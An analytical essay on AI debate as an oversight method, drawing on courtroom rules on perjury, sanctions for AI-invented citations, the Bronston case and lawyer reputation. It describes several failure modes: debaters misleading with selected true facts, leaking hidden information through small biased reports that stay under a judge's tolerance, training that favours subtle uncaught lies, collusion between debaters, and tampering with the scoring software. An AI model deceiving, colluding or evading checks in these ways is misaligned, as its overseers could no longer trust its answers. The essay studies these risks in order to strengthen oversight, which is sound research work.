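Even with a perfect quote checker, the debaters still choose which quotes to use. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this problem with a mathematical model called feature debate. The world is a list of facts, or features, and the answer to the question can be worked out from them. The debaters know the whole list and take turns revealing one fact each. They never reveal a false one, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. After a fixed number of turns, the judge gives the best estimate of the answer based on the facts revealed.

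Suppose the question is whether all ten seals on a tank are sound, and they are. The judge starts by giving each seal, independently, an even chance of being sound. Each debater has five turns. The honest debater can show five sound seals, while the opponent talks only about the colour of the paint. The judge has learned nothing about the other five seals, so it puts the chance that they are all sound at one in 32, or about 3%. Although both debaters have said only true things, the judge is almost certain of the wrong answer.

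Kovařík and Carey prove that debate finds the truth if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, since the honest side can then reveal them all. If the relevant facts outnumber each debater's turns by even one, the error can be as large as possible. They describe two other ways a debate can go wrong. If the question is whether the number of sound seals is even, the judge stays at 50% until a debater reveals the last seal. A debater can also stall by revealing something alarming that has an innocent explanation, such as a warning light on the tank, so that the other side has to use a turn showing that the light is faulty.

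The judge does better when each fact is an independent piece of evidence, as is roughly true of the arguments for and against buying a particular car. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and one side has three facts that multiply the odds by 4, 2 and 2, while the other has one that divides them by 4. All four facts together would bring the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If each side has one turn, each shows its strongest fact, the two cancel out, and the judge stays at 50%. The error comes only from the evidence left unshown, and it no longer matters who speaks last.

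In feature debate, a large advantage for the last speaker is a sign that the verdict may be far from the truth. Researchers can check for this advantage by running the same debate in both orders. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, whether the debaters spoke at the same time or in turn made no significant difference.

The result for the ten seals depends heavily on the judge being naive, meaning that the judge treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. A lawyer who saw the opponent talking about paint would conclude that the opponent had no broken seal to show, by the same reasoning that applies to Bob's unused pixel. The honest debater could also say that all ten seals are sound and challenge the opponent to name one that is not. Kovařík and Carey leave such general claims out of the model, but think that holding debaters to them is probably critical to making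 debate work. Their result is therefore a reason to teach judges to notice what a debater leaves out, but not a reason to expect honest debaters to lose.

Current language models are bad at noticing such gaps. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true posts about real news events so that they suggested a rumour without stating it. In one example, posts about the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* mentioned a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the beginning and reported his death later. The model reading them concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts did not establish. Across 1,090 rumours, 12 of the 14 models accepted the suggested claim more than 65% of the time.

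In that experiment, no opponent argued against the rumour. In a debate, an opponent could point out that the posts do not give the order of the deaths, and a judge could verify this by reading them. The researchers tried a simple version of this by adding a program that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim. The models' decisions became 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate.

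An opponent has less reason to object when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater with several ways to win can choose one that also serves another purpose. A lawyer does this by choosing, from two equally relevant photographs, the one that also shows the defendant's tattoos. In the paper's mathematical example, a debater reports a probability at each step, and the judge tolerates small errors. By adjusting each report slightly, the debater can still win while passing on information about something the judge never asked about, and the amount of information grows with the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy has the opponent look for errors that persist over several rounds, but this gives the judge more work. The proof concerns an idealised debate, so it does not show how often language models would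 do this or whether it would influence people.

### Looking inside the debater

Michael and colleagues note that an AI system may know something from a vast number of examples, as an experienced doctor recognises an illness, and be unable to point to a passage that proves it. To reach that knowledge, discovery would have to examine the model's internals.

Irving and colleagues propose giving the opponent this kind of evidence by letting Bob see the activations from Alice's earlier statements. The training algorithm would treat those activations as fixed, so that Alice does not learn to fill her network with activity designed to confuse Bob. Sharing them would reveal an opponent's private thinking, which *Hickman* protects. A court worries that this would be unfair to the lawyer who did the work, but when the debaters are two copies of a model, their privacy has no benefit that a developer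 should want to preserve.

The judge does not see the activations, however. Bob may know that Alice is lying, but the judge hears only an accusation that Alice will deny. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version in which the debaters also have interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal activity into something people can understand. A debater can inspect its opponent and win by showing the judge evidence of deception. The judge could then examine evidence of what Alice was thinking, though somebody would still have to establish that the tool had interpreted her activations correctly.

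Hubinger doubts that developers could easily train debaters to use such tools. The debaters would have to learn how to inspect a model, that doing so wins debates, and what bad behaviour looks like. Learning what bad behaviour looks like seems to require examples of deceptive models, which developers want to avoid creating. The second debater also has to defend the second-best answer, which it does not believe, so a tool that detects insincerity would flag it in every honest debate. If the tool could reliably show which answer the model believed, the judge could use it directly and would need the debate only to catch the model's sincere mistakes.

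Reasoning traces, the text that many models write while working on an answer, are easier to read than activations. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters wrote out their thinking before each argument, but the judge saw only the argument. Showing the judge the traces as well would be like disclosing a lawyer's notes. The traces are useful only if they record what led to the argument, and Michael and colleagues note that language models are known to give misleading explanations of their own reasoning.

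A trace can also be sincere but wrong. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, five models read the misleading posts and reported their conclusions and reasons. Another model then reviewed these reports alongside the original posts and still accepted the rumour more than half of the time. The reports were often confident as well. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and news event, the model accepted the rumour with a stated confidence of at least 80% in at least half of the runs. A trace gives the judge more to inspect, but the judge still has to check each step against the evidence.

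Training could make traces less informative too. In *Hickman*, the Supreme Court feared that lawyers would stop writing things down if their opponents could demand to see what they wrote. Similarly, if a debater loses whenever its trace reveals a lie, training would favour traces that contain nothing incriminating. Developers could avoid this by reading the traces only after the debate, with no effect on the score, but then the opponent could not use them to expose a lie.

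## Punishment for false statements

Verified quotes and access to an opponent's activations make lies easier to find, but whether debaters keep lying also depends on how lies are punished. In court, a false statement can send a witness to prison or end a lawyer's career, while in AI debate it can only lower a score. AI debate may still discourage lying as well as a trial does, because courts often stop short of their heaviest penalties, and a score can change a model's behavior more reliably than a fine changes a lawyer's.

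### Witnesses swear and lawyers argue

Lying under oath is a crime. The general federal perjury statute covers anyone who, under oath, willfully states something that matters to the case and that "he does not believe to be true". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A witness who honestly misremembers which car they saw has not committed perjury. Judges can also fine or jail people for contempt of court, which means defying the court's authority, for instance by disobeying an order to testify.

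Lawyers do not swear to the facts, and they may argue a case they doubt, for instance by defending a client they suspect is guilty. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, limit how they may do this. Rule 3.3, the duty of candour, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or to offer evidence she knows to be false. If she discovers that her own witness has lied about something important, she must correct it, if necessary by telling the court. She must also disclose a binding precedent against her client if the other side has not cited it. Rule 3.4 forbids her to hide evidence unlawfully, help a witness lie, or tell the jury that she personally believes a witness.

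In federal civil cases, Rule 11 also requires lawyers to check what they file. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, so she can break the rule through carelessness, without lying. She cannot delegate this duty. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who let other people use his login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. One filing still contained a chatbot's note introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court referred him to its grievance committee and later ordered payment of the other side's legal fees. The most serious professional penalty is losing the licence to practise, which a state's highest court usually decides.

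An AI debater acts as both lawyer and witness, because it argues for an answer and also supplies the facts. Jurors can set aside a lawyer's claim that no witness supported, but the judge in an AI debate may have only the debaters' word. Experimenters who assign a debater the wrong answer cannot sensibly punish it for defending that answer, but they can still hold its factual statements to the standard for witnesses. A debater told to argue that a character was a coward could then pick the most damaging scenes but could not invent one. The opponent would have to catch any invented scenes, except where the debater uses verified quotes.

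### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Nobody knows what share of lying witnesses the courts punish, because undiscovered lies are not recorded. Invented legal citations are easier to study because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for an injured airline passenger relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of such incidents, records ten fabricated authorities in the case. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that two lawyers acted in bad faith, partly because they made false and misleading statements to the court.

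The list grew from about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116, about 20%, recorded a professional sanction. In the 158 that recorded a significant payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon. These figures can include the other side's legal fees. Many entries record only a warning.

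Courts have punished lawyers more heavily for lying about false citations than for submitting them. A Colorado lawyer who found the false citations, kept quiet and then blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, though he did not have to serve most of it. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months, adding that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised. *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (Mullane, 2026) extended the suspension of one of the *Lnu* lawyers to the immigration courts.

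Arleesha Wilson's case in Ohio shows that penalties for false statements can be severe and still work poorly. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the city of Cleveland told a federal court that four cases cited in her brief did not exist. The court ordered her to produce them or explain why she could not. She instead filed 1,395 pages of other decisions. At a contempt hearing she offered three cases with similar names, and admitted only under questioning that she had used AI and could not find the originals. The court fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. The Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely that November, for this and for her treatment of other clients.

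The heaviest penalty went to a lawyer who had already been warned about false citations. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations Reach The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal* reports that an English regulator pointed them out in his defence to disciplinary charges, and that he then used AI to write a correction, which contained more. The tribunal struck him off and said it would have done so for this conduct alone, even without the criminal conviction that had brought him before it.

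Some of these penalties may be working. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of court cases involving AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. But lawyers may also have been using better software or making mistakes that are harder to notice.

All these penalties fell on a licensed person, and none changed the model that invented the material. In New Mexico, Stephen Aarons filed a brief in a murder appeal with fictional witnesses generated by ChatGPT. IBTimes Australia's *New Mexico Lawyer Fined $5,000 and Held in Contempt* reports that the state's highest court fined him and referred him for discipline. The next lawyer to ask ChatGPT for a trial summary would have been using the same model. AI debate has no licensed person whose career is at stake, which is a weakness. But its penalty changes the model that made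 the false statement, and so every copy of that model, whereas a fine influences only the lawyers who hear about it.

### A true answer that was not perjury

Samuel Bronston owned a film company that had 37 foreign bank accounts in 1962. After it got into financial trouble, a lawyer for one of its creditors questioned him under oath. The lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and he replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. Both answers were true, but Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and more than $180,000 had passed through it. A jury convicted him of perjury for the second answer, which implied that he had never had a personal Swiss account.

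In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. He had answered a question about himself by talking about his company. An alert lawyer would have noticed and asked again. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the statute punishes witnesses for stating what they do not believe, not for true statements that imply something false. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, a guide for prosecutors, concludes that a jury has to ask whether the witness believed the answer, even if the witness gave it in order to mislead.

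The ruling does not protect every half-truth. The trial judge had given the example of someone who enters a shop fifty times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. Burger doubted that this answer was even technically true, because it responds directly to the question and gives the questioner no reason to press further.

Burger had two reasons for reading the statute narrowly. Honest witnesses often give answers that miss the question because they are nervous or have misunderstood it, and some would be afraid to testify if a jury could later convict them over an implication. He also thought cross-examination protects a trial better than the threat of prosecution. He cited Montesquieu's explanation for why France executed perjurers while England only put them in the pillory. In France the accused could not call his own witnesses, so a false witness was more dangerous.

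On this view, courts have less need for harsh penalties when the other side can answer. That favours AI debate, which always has an opponent and can easily reopen a question. But the argument applies only when the opponent can spot the evasion and has another turn. In a debate with a fixed number of statements, a debater could save an answer like Bronston's for the end.

### How judges treat exposed lies

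If lies are easier to refute than the truth, a debater playing perfectly should never lie under Irving and colleagues' instruction to punish exposed deception.

Michael and colleagues did not instruct judges to punish lying, because human debaters can honestly misread the story and a judge cannot always tell whether somebody lied. They also wanted to see what customs would develop without a rule. They told judges only to estimate which answer the question's author had marked as correct. The judges still usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

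In some of the exceptions, the dishonest side persuaded the judge that the honest side had lied. In others, the honest debater had misread the story and said something false. At least one honest debater lied deliberately, thinking it would help. In about two debates, or 8% of those with wrong verdicts, the dishonest side exposed a false statement by the honest side, and this contributed to the verdict. Judges who followed a strict rule against lying would have reached the wrong answer in those cases too.

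The strict rule therefore rewards good conduct at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a debater correctly says that a medicine is safe but invents a trial to prove it. If the judge rules against the debater, the model is penalized for giving the right answer as well as for inventing the trial. In court, a witness who lied about one thing may face a perjury charge, while the jury remains free to believe the rest of his testimony. A developer could similarly punish lies without requiring a wrong verdict by asking the judge for the probability of each answer and a separate report of exposed lies.

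Michael and colleagues expect a norm of punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve, since stronger debaters should make fewer innocent mistakes. They also suggest letting judges announce the penalty in advance, so researchers can compare norms.

### When lying pays

A lawyer or debater has an incentive to lie when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. Suppose a lawyer can save $3,000 worth of time by not checking her citations. A penalty of $3,000, the median in Vaquill's count, would deter her only if she were certain to be caught. If her chance of being caught were one in ten, the penalty would have to be at least $30,000.

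With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a suspension that cost her $100,000 in fees would be enough to deter her, because the expected cost would be $10,000. But if courts suspended only one in five of the lawyers they caught, the expected cost would fall to $2,000, and she would again save money by skipping the check. She may also fear for her reputation, which this calculation leaves out.

In AI debate, whether a debater gains by lying depends partly on its chance of winning honestly. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and suppose that a lie wins 80% of the time if nobody exposes it and always loses if exposed. A debater that would win 60% of its debates honestly gains by lying only if the chance of exposure is below 25%, since 80% of the remaining 75% is 60%. A debater that would win only 10% honestly gains if the chance of exposure is below 87.5%, because it would probably lose anyway.

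The law can punish lying with a perjury charge on top of the loss of the case. A developer can similarly take extra points from a debater whose lie is exposed. The table shows the effect of subtracting 1 point, the value of a win.

| Chance of winning honestly | Lying pays below this chance of exposure, if a liar only loses | Lying pays below this chance of exposure, if a liar also forfeits 1 point |
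|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% | 39% |
| 30% | 62.5% | 28% |
| 60% | 25% | 11% |

Michael and colleagues' scoring already had a similar effect. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for its answer. Suppose an unexposed lie moves the judge from 50% to 95% and an exposed one moves the judge from 50% to 5%. The unexposed lie raises the debater's score by 0.93, and the exposed one lowers it by 3.32. Lying then raises the expected score only if the chance of exposure is below about 22%. If the score were the judge's probability itself, the threshold would be 50%.

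In training, the debater receives a penalty for every lie that is discovered, at almost no expense to the developer. The penalty does not require a prosecutor, and the debater cannot default on it. AI debate therefore looks much stronger than a court at punishing discovered lies.

But large penalties also discourage honest debaters from saying things that might be wrong. Suppose an honest debater has a 60% chance of winning and remembers a detail that would raise this to 70% if correct. There is a 10% chance that the detail is wrong, in which case the opponent will expose the error and win. If the only penalty is losing, the debater should mention the detail, because its chance of winning becomes 63%. But if a win is worth 1 point and an exposed error also forfeits 1 point, mentioning the detail gives an expected score of 0.53, compared with 0.60 for keeping quiet. The debater then does better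 to keep quiet, and the judge loses a detail that was probably true, which is Burger's worry about frightened witnesses. An extra penalty also means the debate is no longer zero-sum, unless the opponent receives the forfeited point, which would give the opponent more reason to make false accusations.

### Training away the lies that get caught

A penalty, however large, applies only when somebody exposes the lie. Suppose a model tells 100 lies during a round of training. Fifty are crude, and opponents expose 90% of them. The other fifty are subtle, and opponents expose 10%, which brings the total to 50 exposed lies. If training teaches the model to replace every crude lie with a subtle one, it still tells 100 lies, but opponents expose only ten. A developer who watched only the number of exposed lies would think the model had become much more honest.

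Legal penalties select in a similar way. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors in court papers. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescribed real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. Invented cases are the easiest of these to discover because a search turns up nothing, whereas somebody has to read a decision to find that a lawyer misdescribed it. The 26% may therefore understate how often lawyers misdescribe cases. If penalties stopped lawyers from inventing cases, fewer errors would be recorded, but that wouldn't show that lawyers had become more accurate about real ones.

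Selection for subtle lies is stronger in AI debate than in court, because training can include far more debates than any lawyer will argue and adjust the model after each batch. But the opponent also improves. In self-play, it is a copy of the model that learned the lie, so it may have the information needed to expose it. The penalty remains useful as long as opponents get better at exposing lies as quickly as debaters get better at hiding them. If opponents fall behind, a larger penalty does little good, because the chance of detection is still close to zero. Developers can test whether opponents are keeping up by planting known lies in debates and measuring how many the opponents catch.

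### Accurate statements with another purpose

A rule against lying would not catch the debater that Holland and colleagues study, which wins with accurate statements chosen to serve a second purpose. In their example, the debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Several selections of evidence would be enough, and it picks one that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms an untested view about who is to blame.

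Their model gives a debater two objectives. The task objective is to win. The latent objective is anything else the debate could achieve, which they measure as the information the transcript reveals about a hidden fact.

Even an honest search for an answer can reveal more than the answer. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose a bridge has 300 cracked bolts on its north side and 100 on its south side, and the task is to find one of them. A program that tests bolts at random until it finds a cracked one always answers correctly, but 75% of the time its answer is a bolt on the north side, which hints that more of the cracked bolts are there. A debater that could choose where to look first could strengthen or weaken that hint while still giving a correct answer.

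The main result concerns a debate about a long computation, some of whose steps depend on human judgements. It works as follows.

1. At each step, the debater reports the probability that the next result will be 1 instead of 0.
2. The opponent either accepts the report, in which case the two sides draw a random result using that probability, or stops the debate and disputes it.
3. If the opponent disputes a report, the judge samples that one step many times and rules against the debater if the report is off by more than a fixed margin.
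4. If the opponent never objects, the last result decides the debate.

The biased debater estimates each probability honestly, then shifts every report by a small amount Δ, upwards if the hidden fact is true and downwards if it is false. The permitted margin depends on how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final answer, and is 1/600 in the most forgiving case the theorem covers. Holland and colleagues prove that, in that case, a Δ below 1/2400 keeps the debater's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. The information revealed about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until the transcript has revealed most of what there is to learn.

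With Δ at 1/2400, that product reaches 1 after 2400², or about 5.8 million, rounds. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this is only a rough figure. A bias this small is harmless in a debate with ten exchanges, but it matters in a protocol that uses a round for every step of a long computation. The theorem does not cover a debater choosing evidence about a bridge, who has much more freedom than one adjusting probabilities by a fraction of a percentage point.

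The proposed remedy lets the opponent also object to drift, meaning the average error over a window of recent rounds. Honest errors fall in both directions and tend to cancel out, while a constant shift does not. Holland and colleagues prove that when the claim under debate is true, an unbiased debater still wins at least 60% of the time. A debater whose bias is large enough for the window to detect wins at most one time in 150, even though its answer is right.

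The smallest bias that the remedy is guaranteed to catch is inversely proportional to the square root of the window's length. The window has to exceed 256 rounds before the remedy catches any of the small biases that would otherwise go unpunished. With a window of 10,000 rounds, the debater has to make its bias about six times smaller to avoid being caught, and leaking the same amount of information takes about 39 times as many rounds. But the judge has to check 10,000 rounds instead of one.

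Like Bronston, this debater avoids punishment by saying nothing that counts as false. But Burger's reasons for leniency mostly do not apply to it. He noted that fraud law punishes people who create a false impression by selecting true facts, because they choose and arrange what they say. A witness mostly answers lawyers' questions. An AI debater that writes its own arguments is more like someone committing fraud, and developers do not need to worry that the threat of punishment will discourage it from testifying. They could reasonably hold it to the stricter standard, provided someone could detect when it selects facts to mislead.

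Burger's solution, that an alert lawyer should ask another question, also helps less in debate. The lawyer who questioned Bronston wanted to know about his accounts and only had to ask again. A judge who has asked whether a bridge is safe has no reason to ask about its maintenance. The opponent wins by showing that the bridge is safe, so it has little to gain from arguing about why the bridge is unsafe.

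## Reputation and repeated dealings between advocates

Courts can punish only misconduct that somebody can prove, and much sharp practice can't be proved. A lawyer who buries a damaging letter in a late delivery of documents may never have to explain it to a judge, but the opposing lawyer will remember and may tell colleagues. If the two expect to face each other again, fear of a bad reputation can keep a lawyer honest where no rule would. AI debate has no obvious equivalent, and some ways of adding one could make the debaters less honest.

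### Lawyers who can promise what their clients cannot

Gilson and Mnookin, in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), start with a lawsuit that has no lawyers. Able and Baker are dividing $100, and each has some information that helps their case and some that hurts it. Each hands the judge and the other side an envelope at the same time, and can either disclose everything or hide the unfavourable part. If one side hides it, the other has to spend $15 to uncover some of it.

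| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| Able discloses | Able $50, Baker $50 | Able $15, Baker $70 |
| Able hides | Able $70, Baker $15 | Able $35, Baker $35 |

If Baker discloses, Able gets $70 by hiding and $50 by disclosing. If Baker hides, Able gets $35 by hiding and $15 by disclosing. Able does better by hiding either way, and so does Baker, so both hide and get $35 each when they could have had $50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

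A contract to share everything would be hard to enforce, because a judge who has not seen the files cannot tell whether someone broke it. The many steps in a lawsuit don't solve this problem, since both sides can see roughly when it will end. Neither side has a reason to disclose at the last step, so neither has any goodwill to protect at the step before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first exchange.

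Lawyers may face each other for decades, even if their clients rarely sue each other twice. Gilson and Mnookin therefore include a stage before the lawsuit in their model.

1. Each client hires a lawyer and reveals the choice.
2. A client who hired a lawyer known for cooperating, and finds that the opponent hired a "gladiator", can switch to a gladiator at no cost.
3. The lawsuit begins, and from then on nobody can change lawyers.

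Hiring the cooperative lawyer carries no risk, so both clients do it and get $50 each. Real lawsuits come fairly close to this because the plaintiff's complaint names the lawyer, and switching lawyers is cheap at the start but expensive later, when a new one would have to learn the case.

The arrangement needs lawyers who refuse when a client asks them to hide information. In the example, cooperation is worth $15 to each client, so clients might pay a cooperative lawyer an extra $5 a case. A client would gain $20 by hiding information, so would offer a bribe of at most $20. A lawyer who expects more than four further cases at the higher fee would lose more in future fees by accepting the bribe than it is worth. A lawyer on the last case before retirement would have no future fees to lose, but Gilson and Mnookin doubt that this matters much in practice, because people who have cooperated for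 a whole career come to see themselves as cooperative.

Reputation can also deter conduct that courts cannot punish. An opposing lawyer who knows the case will usually notice stalling, even if they cannot prove it to a judge, and other lawyers can act on that lawyer's word.

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the hiring stage in a laboratory. People chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them. Each person earned $5 if both agents always cooperated and $3 if neither ever did. If one agent always cooperated and the other never did, the cooperator's client earned $1 and the other client earned $7. People chose cooperative agents significantly more often when the rules let them switch after seeing that the opponent had not chosen one. But the agents followed fixed instructions, so the experiment shows that clients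 will use trustworthy lawyers, not whether lawyers stay trustworthy when a client offers them money.

Johnston and Waldfogel (2002), in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, studied about 2,000 civil cases filed in 1994 in the federal court for eastern Pennsylvania. Litigants seldom faced the same opponent repeatedly, but their lawyers did. Cases between lawyers who met repeatedly ended sooner and were more likely to settle, even after allowing for how fast each lawyer usually worked. The theory predicts this, although a quick settlement is only indirect evidence of honesty. Lawyers who know each other might settle because they share documents candidly, or because neither wants the work of a trial.

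Repeated dealings do not always produce cooperation. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* examines New Jersey wage disputes that went to arbitration. The parties would have saved money by agreeing not to hire lawyers, and the outcomes would probably have been the same, yet over the years nearly all of them came to hire one.

Gilson and Mnookin also try to explain why American commercial litigation seemed to have become more hostile by the 1990s. Fewer than a dozen firms had over 100 lawyers in 1960, but 251 did by 1986, and in a larger profession two lawyers meet too rarely to learn each other's habits. Misunderstandings also lead to hostility, because most litigators say they cooperate until the other side stops. If one mistakes a reasonable objection for obstruction and retaliates, the other retaliates in turn.

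In some lawsuits, there is also nothing to gain from cooperating. During the 1970s, defendants in New York owed at most 6% interest on damages for the period before judgment, while market rates reached 21.5% by the end of 1980. At that gap, a defendant who owed $1 million could make about $155,000 a year by delaying the case, so no lawyer's reputation could have made a quick settlement attractive.

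### What repeat players gain at other people's expense

Familiarity can also harm people who lack it. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, contrasts repeat players, such as insurers and prosecutors, with "one-shotters", such as accident victims, who go to court once. He offers his argument as speculation based on scattered research. In one court he describes, the clerk got to know representatives of the large creditors over several months, and tended to be more receptive to the creditor's account of a dispute than to the debtor's because he knew only the creditor's representative. The US Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, has earned the Court's trust in a more defensible way, partly by appealing only about a tenth of the cases the government could appeal.

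Repeat players can also influence the rules. A one-shotter, such as an accident victim, cares about the money in one case, but an insurer with a thousand similar cases can settle those likely to set a bad precedent and fight those it expects to win. Galanter quotes a study of American car manufacturers, which could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a dealer's claim that they could have settled for $10,000. Precedents then come to favour the manufacturers, even if every lawyer and judge behaves honestly. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*, a later assessment, concludes that wealthy repeat players come out ahead, although reforms have helped some one-shotters.

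Lawyers can be repeat players even when their clients have only one case. In multidistrict litigation, one federal judge handles related lawsuits from around the country before trial and picks a few lawyers to lead them. The same lawyers are often chosen in one litigation after another. Burch and Williams (2017), in *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation*, argue that few rules, little oversight and very large fees make this arrangement easy to exploit. According to Public Citizen's *The role of repeat players in aggregated litigation*, their data were limited but gave reason to worry that plaintiffs were losing out to their own lawyers and to defendants. *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* defends these lawyers because they can pursue favourable rules for people who will have only one case.

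AI debate looks stronger than a court in this respect, because two copies of a model have the same experience of the judge, so neither has an advantage. But both may know the judge's habits far better than the creditors knew the clerk's. The people who will rely on the verdict lack this knowledge, and neither debater represents them.

### A contest with nothing to share

Able and Baker get $100 between them if both disclose and $70 if both hide. Gilson and Mnookin point out that a prisoner's dilemma cannot be zero-sum, because both players do better when both cooperate. When a divorcing couple divides $2,000 in a bank account, every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other, but both gain if their child does well or if they spend less on lawyers. An AI debate is like the bank account, because the debaters cannot settle or save costs.

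Irving and colleagues conclude that a debater does at least as well by treating each debate separately as by taking earlier ones into account. Suppose two copies of a model hold 100 debates and take turns speaking first. By playing as well as possible each time, either can expect at least 50 wins, whatever the other does. Since there are only 100 wins, no understanding between them could give both more than 50, and a debater that expected fewer would do better to ignore it. Threats don't work either, because a debater that is already arguing as hard as it can cannot threaten to argue harder next time. Able, by contrast, can punish Baker by hiding information next time, which leaves Baker with $35 instead of $50.

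AI debaters may have no future dealings with each other. They have no careers, and they don't remember one another unless designers give them a record of past debates. A lawyer can warn colleagues about misconduct she couldn't prove. A debater that reads its opponent's activations may also detect a lie it can't prove, but it can tell only the judge. AI debate looks weaker than a trial in this respect, though it also needs less trust. Lawyers need trust largely to get unfavourable information from each other, and two debaters with the same file already have it.

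Continuity can even encourage dishonesty, because a lawyer who has made a false statement may keep defending it to protect their reputation. Irving and colleagues suggest a version of debate in which a new pair of debaters makes the two statements in each round and the judge scores each round separately, so no debater has a reason to defend a lie from an earlier round. However, a judge may find it much harder to score a statement in the middle of a debate than the debate as a whole.

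A debating round between two teams is also zero-sum, so rivals who meet all season have no shared gain to protect. A reputation for misusing evidence could still hurt a team if the adjudicators remembered it. AI debate could imitate this by showing the judge each debater's record. Irving and colleagues' conclusion would no longer hold, because it depends on each debate being an independent game, and a debater might give up a win in one debate to be believed in later ones. In self-play, however, both debaters would have the same record, so it could not help the judge choose between them.

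### When debaters can gain together

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, which might make AI debate less like a fight. They rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance, so the debaters could collude by telling lies that sound consistent.

The table shows how this could happen. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and in each debate both debaters have told a lie that the other could expose. "Holding back" means disclosing in the lawsuit and not exposing the opponent's lie in the debates.

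| | Both hold back | Both attack | Only one attacks (attacker, other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and Baker's lawsuit | $50 each | $35 each | $70, $15 |
| Ordinary debate | 0.5 each on average | 0.5 each on average | 1, 0 |
| Debate that pays both 0.8 if both seem honest | 0.8 each | 0.5 each on average | 1, 0 |
| Debate in which an exposed liar also forfeits 1 point | 0.5 each on average | −0.5 each on average | 1, −1 |

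In an ordinary debate, the debaters gain nothing by sparing each other. The 0.8 reward for doing so turns the debate into a prisoner's dilemma. In a single debate, a debater does better by exposing its opponent, which earns 1 instead of 0.8. But if the opponent would retaliate in every later debate, the debater gains 0.2 once and loses 0.3 each time they meet again. Repeated debates could then keep two debaters lying together, just as repeated dealings keep two lawyers candid. Copies of one model might lie together even in a single debate if each expected the other to make the same choice.

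The forfeited point, meant to discourage lying, has the same side effect. If it went to the opponent instead, debaters who exposed each other would again average 0.5, so they would gain nothing from a truce.

Opposing lawyers can collude too. Gilson and Mnookin describe two lawyers who prolong a case because both earn more from a longer one. Each client relies mainly on their own lawyer to notice misconduct by the other side, so if both lawyers take part, the clients may not find out. The judge in an AI debate likewise relies on each debater to expose the other's misconduct. A company can hire an in-house lawyer to monitor its outside lawyers, and a developer could monitor debaters in a similar way by checking a sample of debates on questions with known answers.

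Zero-sum scoring removes this incentive only while the scoring is secure. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater breaking into the software that runs the debate and changing it so that both sides always win. The opponent could win by reporting the attempt before it succeeded, but would have no reason to report it afterwards.

### The developer's reputation and the model's record

Gilson and Mnookin suggest that a law firm can guarantee cooperation better than a lawyer working alone. The firm has more to lose, outlasts its members and has a reason to supervise them. An AI developer is in a similar position, since it runs every copy of its model and could lose customers if the model were found to win arguments dishonestly.

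A firm's interests can still differ from those of its lawyers. A junior lawyer who needs billable hours to become a partner may pick fights that help their own career, while the firm suffers most of the damage to its reputation. Similarly, an AI debater that lies successfully wins the debate, while the damage falls on its developer. The developer can penalize the debater for that damage in training, but only if somebody catches the lie.

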